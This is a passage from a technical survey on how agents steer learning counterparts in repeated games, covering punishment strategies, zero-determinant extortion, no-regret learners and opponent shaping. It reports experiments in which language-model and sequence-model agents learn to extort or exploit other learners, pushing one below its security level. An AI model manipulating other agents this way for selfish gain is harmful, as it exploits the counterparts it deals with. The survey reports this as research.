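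In the assurance game, each player wants to match the other, and two learners may settle on mutual defection as easily as on mutual cooperation. Bully solves this problem by always cooperating, much as the buyer does by committing to D. Bully's average payoff is 2.85 instead of 3 only because the follower sometimes chooses at random and so defects in about 5% of rounds.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Bully can do no better than defect, and only Godfather and Q1 reach cooperation together. Q1 remembers its own last action, which is what it needs to predict Godfather's next action, and its discount factor is well above 2/3.

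Q0 tends to attribute the reward for cooperating to defecting. Suppose it has been defecting and cooperates once. Godfather is still retaliating, so Q0 gets 0. Godfather cooperates in the next round, but by then Q0 is usually defecting again and gets 5, which raises its estimate of the value of defecting. Results varied widely between runs, which Littman and Stone take as a sign that Godfather did sometimes get Q0 to cooperate.

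Godfather does much better against Q0 in chicken. In that game, the best immediate reply to a defecting leader is to cooperate, which earns 1.5 instead of 1, so the punishment pushes even a follower without memory toward cooperation. Littman and Stone's preliminary look at these runs suggested a cycle in which the learner cooperates for a while, tries defecting, does well at first, and returns to cooperation once the punishment takes effect.

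In Chicken, selfish and well-meaning designers would also prefer different strategies. Bully earns the leader about 0.4 to 0.5 more than Godfather, but its intended outcome gives the leader 3.5 and the other player 1.5, a total of 5, while Godfather's gives them 3 each, a total of 6. When two Bullies play each other, both defect and get 1 each.

A threat works only if the follower can connect the punishment with what it did, so a fixed action is safer wherever one is enough. Where a conditional policy is necessary, the designer has to fit it to the counterpart. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of computer tournaments and found none that performs well across diverse settings.

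### Punishing at the lowest cost

Godfather's punishment minimises the follower's payoff, regardless of the effect on the leader's. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) seek a deterrent that sacrifices less of the leader's payoff. In a Stackelberg punishment, the leader sets a cap θ on the follower's payoff and chooses the policy that is best for itself among those that keep a best-responding follower at or below θ. This adds only one constraint to the linear programs for a single round. A designer with a wider objective can replace the leader's payoff with W to find the punishment that reduces welfare least.

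Their example is a self-driving car that meets a human driver at a one-lane bridge. The car that starts closer has the right of way, but a human who drives onto the bridge anyway can force a cautious self-driving car to back off. Each driver's reward starts at 13 cents and falls by a cent for every two seconds it takes to cross. Cooper and colleagues solved a simplified version of this game, a tree with about 2.6 million positions, and found three kinds of behaviour:

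- If θ is at least 12 cents, the car lets the human cross first.
- If θ is between 10 and 12 cents, it always crosses first, as fast as it can.
- If θ is below 10 cents, it crosses first but waits on the bridge to hold the human up.

With no cap, the car would always push ahead, because that maximizes its own payoff. The harshest punishment is to block the bridge forever. Cooper and colleagues set θ at 2 cents, which makes the car block the human for 18 seconds and then move on.

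The self-driving car normally followed the right-of-way rules and used the punishment only in the round after a human had bullied it. In the simplified game, a human gets about 12 cents by going first and 10 by waiting, so bullying gains the human about 2 cents. The punishment in the next round costs them at least 8. A much milder punishment would be enough to deter a perfectly rational driver.

In an online experiment with 20 rounds per person, 37 participants faced this policy and 18 faced a car that always gave way. Of the 31 people who bullied the punishing car at least once, 14 never did so again, while all 16 who bullied the control car did it again. The punishing car also honked when bullied and throughout the punishment round, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the punishment from that of the horn. Cooper and colleagues report that, without the horn, people didn't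 understand why the car behaved as it did.

### Enforcing a relation between the two payoffs

Tit-for-tat also gives both players the same average payoff over an endless game without discounting, whatever the follower does. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that tit-for-tat belongs to a large family of policies, called zero-determinant strategies, that let one player force a linear relation between the two average payoffs.

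The policy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. It works because of how the leader's cooperation changes between rounds. The change after each round is the leader's probability of cooperating next, minus 1 if it has just cooperated or 0 if it has just defected. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because every round except the first and last counts once as the current round and once as the next. If the leader makes the change proportional to some weighted combination of the two payoffs, that combination must also average zero.

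Suppose the leader wants its gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 to be three times the follower's gain. Then (leader's payoff − 1) − 3 × (follower's payoff − 1) must average zero. Setting each change to 1/26 of this expression's value keeps all four probabilities between 0 and 1.

| Previous round | Combination | Change | Probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | −4 | −4/26 | 22/26 |
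| Only the leader cooperated | −13 | −13/26 | 13/26 |
| Only the follower cooperated | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson call this extortion. The follower can raise its payoff only by raising the leader's gain three times as much, and it does best by cooperating in every round. The leader then defects in 4 of every 11 rounds and gets 3.73 on average, while the follower gets 1.91. A longer memory doesn't help the follower escape. As the extortion factor grows, the payoffs approach 4.33 for the leader and 1 for the follower, the same limit a selfish leader faces under the folk theorem, and the follower's incentive to cooperate disappears.

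A generous policy instead makes any shortfall from the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3 larger for the leader than for the follower. An equaliser fixes the follower's average payoff at a chosen value between 1 and 3. The table compares an example of each with tit-for-tat.

| Policy | Relation it enforces | Payoffs if the follower always cooperates | Payoffs if the follower always defects | Follower's gain from cooperating |
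|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Equal payoffs | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Extortionate | Leader's gain over 1 is three times the follower's | 3.73, 1.91 | 1, 1 | 0.91 |
| Generous | Leader's shortfall from 3 is three times the follower's | 3, 3 | 0.69, 2.23 | 0.77 |
| Equaliser | Follower always gets 2 | 3.67, 2 | 0.75, 2 | 0 |

Full cooperation is the follower's best response to the first three. Tit-for-tat and the generous policy then produce the highest total, 6, while extortion produces 5.64. Tit-for-tat also gives the follower by far the strongest incentive. Generosity is useful mainly when the follower retaliates too. If two tit-for-tat players get out of step, they take turns punishing each other forever, but a generous leader eventually lets a defection pass, ending the cycle.

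Against an equaliser, every policy is a best response, so the total could be anything from 2.75 to 5.67. An equaliser alone is therefore a poor way to steer the follower. But Press and Dyson point out that the leader can slowly change the value it enforces. For example, it could make the follower's payoff depend on some feature of the follower's last 1,000 moves, and so reward whatever behaviour it chooses without paying any money. The leader can't fix its own payoff in the same way.

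In *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) note that most generic strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma don't encourage cooperation, because the best response to them is to defect every time. They recommend that the agent enforce equal payoffs, because a counterpart that can gain only when the agent gains is in effect playing a cooperative game. They also extend the method to games whose payoffs change with the state of the environment, and give an algorithm that lets an agent learn such a policy from experience.

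Even when cooperation is the best response, the follower may not find it. In Press and Dyson's simulations, a follower that improved its policy in small steps always reached full cooperation, but they had no general proof. *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (2021) gives examples of prisoner's dilemmas in which such a follower gets stuck at a policy that no small change improves, although a better one exists. A follower that suspects an extortionate leader might relent also has a reason to hold out for a fairer share by refusing to cooperate, even though refusing lowers both players' payoffs.

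### What enforcement requires

Press and Dyson assumed two actions per player and no discounting. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (Dimou and McAvoy, 2025) extends the theory to discounted games with any finite number of actions and to nonlinear relations. The paper gives an exact test of whether a leader can enforce a given relation and a way to compute the lowest discount factor at which it can. Both calculations take polynomial time.

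They also prove that a long memory gives the leader no extra power, because a simple policy can enforce any relation that a complicated one can. The simple policy mixes between two fixed ways of playing, and sets the mixture using only the follower's last action and the leader's own previous mixture. This helps a designer who wants others to be able to check the policy.

For the payoffs used here and a factor χ greater than 1, their formula for the lowest discount factor reduces to (2χ + 3)/(4χ + 1) for both extortion and generosity. Enforcing χ = 3 requires a discount factor of at least 0.69, and χ = 1.5 requires at least 0.86. As χ approaches 1, the requirement approaches 1, so no policy can enforce exactly equal payoffs in this game if there is any discounting. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a follower that always defects against tit-for-tat averages 1.4 and the leader averages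 0.9, because the follower defects while the leader cooperates in the first round, which has the most weight.

Enforcement has to hold against every possible follower, including one that harms itself. This matters less for steering, which only has to work on a follower that pursues its own interest. Tit-for-tat makes cooperation a best response when γ ≥ 2/3, even though it doesn't equalise payoffs exactly.

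The same distinction applies when the follower can leave. Zero-determinant strategies balance a gain in one round against a correction in a later one, and a follower who leaves in between avoids the correction. *Strategic Exit and Unilateral Control* (Kangas, 2026) proves that if the follower can leave after any round, the leader can guarantee only relations that already balance within each round. In the prisoner's dilemma, the leader must then cooperate with the same probability every round, and can guarantee only a relation between the two players' total payoffs and the expected length of the relationship. Kangas doesn't predict when followers will leave, though, and a self-interested follower has good reason to stay if, for example, leaving is worth nothing and each further round of cooperation is worth 3.

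Enforcement can also fail because the leader or follower cares about more than the payoffs in the table. *Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency* (Liu, Wang and Wu, 2026) models players who bear an internal penalty when they act against their own values. In this model, no policy can enforce an exact linear relation between the players' payoffs, but a player can still enforce a bound, such as keeping the other's payoff below a given value.

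### When everyone knows the last round

Many interactions have a fixed end, such as a contract for ten deliveries. If each delivery is a round of a prisoner's dilemma, both players defect in the tenth because no later punishment is possible. Nothing they do in the ninth round can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes that mutual defection is the only equilibrium if the players know the number of rounds, but that cooperation becomes possible if they can't tell how long the game will last.

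A leader who can commit for the whole game doesn't need an uncertain ending. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns, 2024) studies leaders who commit to an algorithm, a complete rule for choosing each action from the history so far. In a ten-round game against grim trigger, the follower does best by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last. Its total payoff is then 32, compared with 30 if it never defects or first defects in round nine, and less than 30 if it defects earlier.

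| Leader's policy over ten rounds | Leader's total | Follower's total | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Grim trigger | 27 | 32 | 59 |
| Defect for five rounds, then cooperate; defect for the rest of the game if the follower ever defects | 37 | 17 | 54 |

For a designer who maximises the sum, the known ending lowers that sum by just 1, from a possible 60. But the leader has to cooperate in the last round even though the follower will predictably defect. A developer who could change the policy just before that round would gain 1 by making the leader defect. A follower who expected this would defect a round earlier, and cooperation could unravel back to the first round.

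The policy in the last row shows how a selfish leader can use the same power. It makes the follower cooperate through five rounds in which it gets nothing, in return for five better rounds later. The better rounds must come last, because a follower that had already received them would have nothing left to lose by defecting.

Collina and colleagues turn this into a general method:

1. Calculate the follower's security level and the punishment that holds it there.
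2. Use a linear program to find the mix of outcomes that is best for the leader and gives the follower at least its security level on average.
3. Arrange those outcomes in a fixed sequence, with the follower's worst rounds first.
4. Add one or more "treats" at the end, rounds that give the follower its highest possible payoff.
5. Publish the sequence and punish any departure from it for the rest of the game.

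In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish leader does best when both players cooperate in one third of the rounds and only the follower cooperates in the rest. In an 11-round game, only the follower cooperates for the first six rounds, both cooperate for the next three, and only the leader cooperates in the last two, which are treats for the follower. The leader averages 3.55 per round and the follower 1.73. The leader's average approaches the 4.33 limit as the game gets longer, because treats make up a smaller share of the rounds. Using W in the linear program instead produces mutual cooperation followed by a treat, as the grim trigger does.

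Publishing the sequence also makes the follower's task manageable. Collina and colleagues show that finding the best response to an arbitrary leader algorithm can be computationally hard, even if the algorithm runs quickly. When the leader publishes a sequence with a clear punishment, the follower only has to check that complying is better for it than deviating. The method doesn't extend to two followers, because even approximating the best commitment is NP-hard in that case.

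They also prove that an agent that learns from its own results can make a poor leader. Many learning algorithms try to keep regret low. Regret is the extra payoff an agent would have earned by playing its best fixed action against the same follower actions. Their example is the purchasing game with the leader's payoffs divided by four. A buyer that always plays D adds 1 to its regret every round, because U would have earned it 1 more. Any algorithm that comes close to the best commitment payoff in this game has regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A buyer's agent that learns to reduce regret will therefore drift away from the commitment that made the supplier cooperate.

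## Leading counterparts that learn as they play

A follower that knows the leader's policy responds to the policy itself. Many counterparts don't know the policy and respond instead to what has happened so far, so the order of the leader's actions matters as well as how often it plays each one.

Suppose the supplier in the purchasing game always makes the type of part that would have earned it more against all the buyer's past actions, choosing custom parts in a tie. The buyer pays for tooling (D) in 50 of 100 rounds. If it plays D in the first 50, the supplier makes custom parts throughout, because D remains the buyer's more frequent past action until the end. The buyer then averages 2.5 per round and the supplier 0.5. If the buyer plays U in the first 50 rounds instead, the supplier makes standard parts from the second round on, and both average about 0.5.

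### Leading a teammate step by step

Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein (2009), in *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team*, studied a learner with an even shorter memory. Their leader works with a teammate that always plays the best response to the leader's last action. The two share one payoff, so they have no conflict of interest:

| | Teammate plays b0 | Teammate plays b1 | Teammate plays b2 |
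|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a0 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Leader plays a1 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Leader plays a2 | 0 | 33 | 40 |

The leader and its teammate start at (a0, b0), perhaps because the teammate doesn't trust the leader to do its part in a better joint action. The best outcome is (a2, b2), worth 40. The cost of a path is the total shortfall from 40 until they reach (a2, b2).

| Path | Leader's actions | Payoffs | Cost |
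|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | a0, a2, a2, … | 25, 0, 40, … | 15 + 40 = 55 |
| Gradual | a0, a1, a2, a2, … | 25, 10, 33, 40, … | 15 + 30 + 7 = 52 |

The gradual path takes one more round but loses less payoff, because playing a1 leads the teammate to play b1, and moving to a2 then does little harm.

Stone and colleagues find the cheapest path by dynamic programming, which solves short problems first and builds longer ones from them. The leader's last action fixes the teammate's next one, so the program only has to work out the cheapest continuation after each leader action:

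1. After a2, the teammate plays b2. The leader repeats a2 at no further cost.
2. After a1, the teammate plays b1. The leader plays a2, which costs 7.
3. After a0, the teammate plays b0. Going straight to a2 costs 40. Going to a1 costs 30, plus the 7 from step 2, for a total of 37.

Adding 15 for the opening round gives 52. The program only needs to consider paths with at most as many steps as the player with fewer actions has actions. If a path used the same leader action twice, the leader could skip the steps in between and avoid the losses from those steps, and a similar argument applies to the teammate's actions. The running time therefore grows only with the cube of the number of actions.

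Gradual paths are common in larger tables. Stone and colleagues found that a gradual path was best from at least one starting point in 44 of 1,000 random three-by-three tables and in 928 of 1,000 ten-by-ten tables.

A longer memory changes the best path and makes it harder to find. If the teammate responds to the frequencies of the leader's last three actions, the leader has to repeat each action until the teammate switches. The direct path then costs 95 and the gradual one 96 (Stone and colleagues print 106, but the same cost rule gives 96), so the leader should now go straight to a2. The program also has to track every possible sequence of recent actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with memory length. In under 30 seconds on a laptop of the time, it could solve a 60-by-60 table for a memory of one action, but only a nine-by-nine for three and a four-by-four for five.

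The teammate's mistakes also affect which cell the leader should aim for. In one example, the best cell is worth 100, but the other cells in its row are worth 70, 70 and 98. Another row has payoffs of 70, 98, 99 and 80. If the teammate acts at random 30% of the time, the leader should still aim for the 100. At 40%, it should aim for the 99, because the other payoffs in that row are better on average.

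### When a second learner gets in the way

A leader with one teammate that learns as it plays can always reach the best outcome eventually. Agmon and Stone (2012), in *Leading Ad Hoc Agents in Joint Action Settings with Multiple Teammates*, show that this guarantee fails with two learners, because they also respond to each other. In their example, the team could earn 20 if both learners switched actions, but if only one switches, the payoff falls. Each learner sees the other keep its current action, so neither switches, whatever the leader does. The leader can raise the team's payoff from 5 to at most 8.

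Longer memory in the learners doesn't reliably help the agent lead them to the best outcome. Agmon and Stone give one game in which that outcome becomes reachable when the learners remember two rounds instead of one, and another in which it becomes unreachable. They also prove that when memory can exceed one round, finding the length of the longest optimal path is NP-hard, even with a single learner.

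The leader may also misjudge who it is dealing with. *Modeling Uncertainty in Leading Ad Hoc Teams* (Agmon, Barrett and Stone, 2014) describes a team of four with two simple learners, a leader, and an agent that might be either another simple learner or a second informed leader. If the leader wrongly takes the unknown agent for a simple learner, the two known learners can get stuck in a cycle worth 3.5 per round, when 20 was available. In teams of two or three, the same mistake only means that the team loses more payoff on the way to its long-run outcome. Agmon and colleagues therefore have the leader compare actions first by their expected long-run outcome, and by the payoff lost on the way only if the outcomes tie.

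### Learners that keep regret low

Most theory about learners assumes less about how they work and more about how well they do. The usual measure is regret, the shortfall from the best fixed action. For a follower after T rounds, it is

R(T) = max over b of Σ u(aₜ, b) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ),

where aₜ and bₜ are the two players' actions in round t and u is the follower's payoff. The follower is a no-regret learner if R(T)/T goes to zero as T grows.

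The supplier that follows the overall record doesn't guarantee low regret. If the buyer alternates between U and D, starting with U, the supplier is always one step behind and earns nothing in 100 rounds, while either fixed action would have earned 50. Low regret for the supplier also doesn't mean a good outcome for the buyer. In the two 100-round sequences at the start of this section, the supplier's regret was 0 and 1, yet the buyer averaged five times as much in one as in the other.

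A standard remedy is follow-the-regularised-leader, where the "leader" is the action with the best record so far, not the leading player. The learner keeps a running total y(b) of what each action b would have earned, and chooses the mix x that maximises Σ x(b)y(b) − h(x), where h is a penalty that is smaller for more even mixes. The penalty stops the learner from switching abruptly between actions when their totals are close.

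With one common choice of h, this becomes multiplicative weights, also called Hedge. The learner plays action b with probability proportional to e^(ηy(b)), where η is the learning rate. The formula resembles quantal response, but it uses each action's total past payoff instead of its expected payoff under a known policy.

In the purchasing game, the total for custom parts minus the total for standard parts equals the number of times the buyer has played D minus the number of times it has played U. With η = 0.1 and no history, a supplier facing steady D makes custom parts 73% of the time after 10 rounds, 88% after 20 and 95% after 30. The buyer can expect about seven wasted toolings in all. If it has already played U for 50 rounds, it can expect about 51, because it must play D 50 times before the two totals are equal. A designer who wants the buyer to end up playing D should therefore have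 it play D from the start.

If the leader sticks to one policy, the response margin limits how often any no-regret learner responds wrongly. Each wrong response lowers the follower's payoff by at least the margin on average, so the expected number of wrong responses is at most the follower's regret divided by the margin. The margin is 1 when the buyer always plays D and 0.2 at p = 0.6, so for the same regret, the limit is five times as high at p = 0.6.

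### What one player can steer by its actions alone

A player can also influence a learner without a fixed policy, by changing its own mixed strategy over time. In *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games*, Zhang, Du and Dong (2026) asked which states a player could steer a learner to this way, without changing the payoffs. The learner's state is its current mix of actions, and an interior state gives every action positive probability. They assume that the player, called the controller, knows the game and how the learner works, and that learning is continuous instead of in rounds.

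They prove that the controller can move the learner from any interior state to any other exactly when two conditions hold:

- **Neutralising strategy.** The controller has a mix, using all of its actions, that gives the learner the same expected payoff from every action.
- **Rank condition.** Write the learner's payoffs as a matrix with a row for each learner action and a column for each controller action, and subtract each column's average from its entries. With n learner actions, the result must have rank n − 1.

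The neutralising strategy keeps the learner's strategy fixed. It plays every controller action with positive probability, so the controller can slightly raise or lower the probability of any of them. The rank condition ensures that these small changes can move the learner's strategy in every independent direction.

Rock-paper-scissors meets both conditions. The controller neutralises the learner by playing the three actions equally often, and the adjusted matrix has rank 2. To make the learner favour rock, the controller can play scissors two thirds of the time and rock one third. Rock then earns the learner 2/3 per round on average, while paper and scissors each lose it 1/3, so rock's lead in total payoff grows by 1 per round. A learner that uses multiplicative weights with η = 0.1 raises its probability of playing rock from 1/3 to 80% in about 21 rounds. The controller can then hold it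 at 80% by returning to the equal mix.

Zhang, Du and Dong then change one number, so that the learner earns 3 instead of 0 when both players choose scissors. The rank is still 2, but the only neutralising mix is two thirds rock and one third scissors, which leaves out paper. Against rock or scissors, the learner's rock earns the average of what its other two actions would earn, and against paper it earns less. Rock's total earnings can therefore never exceed the average of the other two actions' totals. If the learner uses multiplicative weights and starts with an even mix, no controller can get it to play rock more than a third of the time.

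The purchasing game passes the test, with an even mix of U and D as the neutralising strategy. The prisoner's dilemma fails because defecting beats cooperating by at least 1 whatever the leader does. Even a leader playing tit-for-tat can't teach this kind of learner to cooperate, because the learner compares its actions only within each round and never credits its own cooperation with the leader's cooperation in the next. The Q-learner with memory did make that connection when it played against Godfather.

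With several learners, Zhang, Du and Dong give conditions that are sufficient but not necessary. In one example, a controller with only two independent ways to push three learners can still reach any combination of interior states. It alternates its pushes, much as a driver gets a car sideways into a parking space by going back and forth.

These results cover which states the controller can reach, but not what either player earns along the way. They apply only when the controller knows the learner's payoffs.

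### Steering with payments

An outsider with money can steer players under much weaker assumptions. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) study a mediator who watches the players and can pay them after each round. The players can use any no-regret method.

A fixed total budget for payments isn't enough in a long game, because players stuck in a bad equilibrium can ignore it forever while their average regret still goes to zero. A total that grows more slowly than the number of rounds is enough if nobody randomises in the target equilibrium. The mediator pays a small reward for the target action and compensates players when others' deviations would make that action a bad choice. The target action is then dominant for everyone, and no compensation is due once they all play it. In games where each round is a single simultaneous choice,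 the average payment and the average distance from the target both shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, that is 0.1 over 10,000 rounds and 0.01 over 100 million. Steering players to an equilibrium in which some of them randomise can also require the mediator to recommend actions to them.

This is cheap because the players have no reason to leave the target once they reach it. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) shows that some other targets require payments that never shrink. The outcome (D, R) in the purchasing game is one of these if the buyer is a selfish learner. An outsider would have to pay the buyer about 1 in every round, the same amount that Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula gives for a single round.

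The mediator doesn't need to know the players' payoffs in advance. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) gives a method that infers them from how players react to different payments, works out the best target and steers towards it, using only the observed outcome of each round. Average payments shrink more slowly, in proportion to T^(−1/8), so over 100 million rounds they fall only to 0.1, again ignoring constants. The paper also cites results showing that a leader who steers only through its own actions can fail without certain information about the follower. A designer with some money to spend could therefore use small payments to make up for poor knowledge of the counterpart.

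### The best path is hard to find

A leader that can reach a state still has to find a good way there, which is computationally hard in general. In *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) prove this even for a leader that faces multiplicative weights and knows the game and the learning rate exactly. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a sequence of actions whose total payoff over T rounds is within cT of the best, for some small constant c. In the worst case, the leader's average shortfall per round therefore doesn't shrink to zero as the game gets longer.

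The proof builds games in which the best order of actions reveals the shortest tour through a set of cities, where every pair of cities is a distance of 1 or 2 apart. Even finding a tour within about 0.2% of the shortest is NP-hard.

This rules out a general-purpose program for computing the optimal sequence, but an agent may still be able to steer well in a particular game. The guaranteed shortfall may be very small. Assos and colleagues also list cases with efficient solutions, including games with two actions per player, learners with a short memory, and some auctions and contracts.

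A well-meaning designer may not need the best sequence, since a fixed policy with a large response margin does well against any no-regret learner. Exact timing matters more to a leader that wants to exploit the learner. For example, in some repeated auctions a seller can take the full value of the trade from a buyer that uses a common kind of no-regret method, but would get less from a buyer that thought ahead.

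### Opponent shaping

When the leader can't find the best path, it can try to learn a good one. Opponent shaping trains an agent to account for how its behaviour changes what other agents learn. Jakob Foerster and colleagues started this line of work in 2018 with Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA).

An ordinary learner adjusts its policy in whatever direction raises its own payoff, as if the other player's policy were fixed. A LOLA agent expects the other player to make one such adjustment and includes its effect. If each policy has a single parameter, θ₁ for the shaper and θ₂ for the other player, the shaper moves θ₁ in the direction of

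∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · ∂V₁/∂θ₂ · ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂,

where V₁ and V₂ are the two players' expected payoffs and η is the size of the other player's learning step. The first term is the ordinary adjustment. The second multiplies how much the shaper gains when the other player changes by how much the shaper can influence that change.

In the purchasing game, let the parameters be the probabilities of D and R. Switching from U to D directly lowers a selfish buyer's payoff by 1, so the first term is −1. The buyer gains 2 if the supplier moves from standard to custom parts, and the last factor is also 2, so the whole expression is −1 + 4η, and the buyer moves towards D only if η is above 1/4. At that rate, a supplier facing certain D raises its probability of making custom parts by 25 percentage points in a single update. If the supplier learns more slowly, LOLA moves towards U just as an ordinary learner does,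 because it counts the benefit of only one update. Replacing V₁ with W doesn't solve the problem. If W is the sum of payoffs and both players currently choose each action with probability 1/2, the threshold is again 1/4.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, report that two LOLA agents learn tit-for-tat when they play each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. LOLA's main weaknesses are that it is short-sighted and requires knowledge of the other player's learning rule. It also relies on second derivatives, which are noisy when the agent estimates them from play.

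Meta-game methods avoid these problems by treating the other player's learning as part of a longer game. In Model-Free Opponent Shaping, from 2022, each move of the longer game is a choice of policy for a whole episode, after which the other player updates. The shaper learns by trial and error which choices bring high rewards over many updates, without needing to know the update rule. This resembles the two-phase training of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, except that rewards count while the follower is still learning. A later version, SHAPER, uses one recurrent network whose memory covers both the current episode and earlier ones. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, note that such methods assume a "naive" counterpart that updates often and a shaper that updates slowly. This assumption doesn't hold when two shapers face each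 other.

Advantage alignment is cheaper to run. An action's advantage is how much better it is for a player than that player's average in the same situation. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, give the formula for the adjusted advantage that agent i learns from at time t:

Aᵢ(t) + βγ · Σⱼ [Σₖ γ^(t−k) Aᵢ(k)] · Aⱼ(t),

where j runs over the other players, k over earlier times, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the effect. If play has recently gone well for the agent, the sum in brackets is positive and the agent learns to favour actions that are good for the others. If play has gone badly, it learns to favour actions that hurt them. For example, if an action costs the agent 1 and benefits one other player by 1, the agent's recent advantages add up to 3 and βγ is 0.5, the adjusted advantage is −1 +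 1.5 = 0.5, so the agent learns to take it. The result is a gradual form of reward and punishment. It assumes that the others choose actions according to their estimated long-run value, so that they will respond to it.

Duque and colleagues tested advantage alignment in a simulation of companies and investors over a century of climate risk. Agents trained with it ended up with more total wealth than agents trained with standard methods, while spending less on preventing climate damage. But the simulation became a social dilemma only after the researchers made that spending 70 times as effective as in the original version. Also, all the agents in each group were trained the same way, so the results don't show what a single shaper could do among ordinary learners.

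*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) models changes in the other player's beliefs instead of changes in its policy. The method improved play in simple games with partly shared interests. In more complex games with hidden roles, the results depended heavily on how accurately the agent estimated future payoffs and on the size of its learning signal.

### Shaping language models

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether language models can shape each other's learning. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, and each chose between two actions by producing a single token. Each episode lasted 20 rounds. One player, an ordinary learner, saw the last pair of actions and updated its weights after every episode. The other, the shaper, also saw a running count of all earlier outcomes and updated only after five episodes, so it could learn how its play affected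 the other model's updates.

In a stag hunt, two players do best if both hunt stag, but hunting hare is safer. Two ordinary learners settled on hare in 90% of runs. With a shaper, the players settled on stag in every run. The table gives average payoffs per round after training.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
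| Prisoner's dilemma, with a bonus to the shaper for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |

The last three rows show what the same method does with a selfish objective. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated just enough to keep its counterpart cooperating, and then slowly stopped. The counterpart ended up with 0.10 per round, far below its security level of 1. No extortion policy can push a follower that responds optimally below its security level, and a no-regret learner would not have stayed below it for long. The sum of payoffs still rose from 2 to 4.06, so a designer who looked only at the sum would count this as an improvement.

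Shapers also exploited counterparts that started out much less cooperative, though this took longer. Seeing the running count wasn't enough by itself to produce the effect.

The bonus in the second row changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome. Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs. In equilibrium, the shaper then cooperates and its counterpart defects, because the shaper's cooperation raises the pair's total payoff whatever the counterpart does. As in the purchasing game, an agent with a welfare goal has no credible threat.

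The stag hunt result is the most encouraging for a designer, but a simpler method than shaping may be enough to produce it. A leader that always hunts stag also teaches a learner to hunt stag, just as Bully led Q-learners to cooperate in the assurance game. All the experiments used one small model and games with two actions, and the players couldn't talk to each other.

### Cooperation from varied training partners

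Most deployed language models adapt within a conversation, even though their weights aren't updated after each one. Weis and colleagues show that this adaptation also makes an agent open to shaping. They trained small sequence models, which predict what comes next from everything so far, on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple programs with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome. The agents weren't told which kind of opponent they faced.

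The agents learned to cooperate with each other under either of two training methods, without any special mechanism for shaping. The agents ended up defecting when Weis and colleagues either removed the simple programs or told each agent who its opponent was.

Further experiments traced how cooperation arose:

1. An agent trained only against the varied programs learned to identify its opponent during a game and switch to the best response.
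2. Weis and colleagues then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, pushing the frozen one to cooperate while taking the larger share.
3. When two extortionate agents trained against each other, each one's pressure made the other more cooperative, and continued training reinforced the change.

Here every learning agent had the same kind of training. A designer who controls only one agent can't arrange that. The second step, which is closer to that designer's position, ended in extortion, and the agents cooperated only when the other side could resist.

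## Steering many selfish counterparts at once: traffic routing

A company that runs a fleet of self-driving cars shares the roads with thousands of other drivers. Each driver alone has almost no effect on traffic, so rewarding or punishing individual drivers would achieve little. But drivers respond to travel times, so the company can influence them by changing how crowded each road is.

The standard example has two roads from home to work. The short road takes time x, where x is the share of all traffic that uses it, and the long road always takes 1. Since x can't exceed 1, the short road is never slower, so selfish drivers all take it and every trip takes 1. The average travel time is x² + (1 − x), which is lowest when half the traffic uses each road. Half the trips then take 1/2 and half take 1, for an average of 3/4.

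The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost. With total travel time as the social cost, it is 1 ÷ 3/4, or 4/3, in this example. It is never higher than 4/3 in a network where travel times rise linearly with traffic. As travel times rise more steeply, the ratio can grow without limit, even with only two roads. If the short road takes x¹⁰, selfish drivers still take 1 each, while the lowest possible average is about 0.28, so the price of anarchy is about 3.5.

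### Controlling part of the traffic

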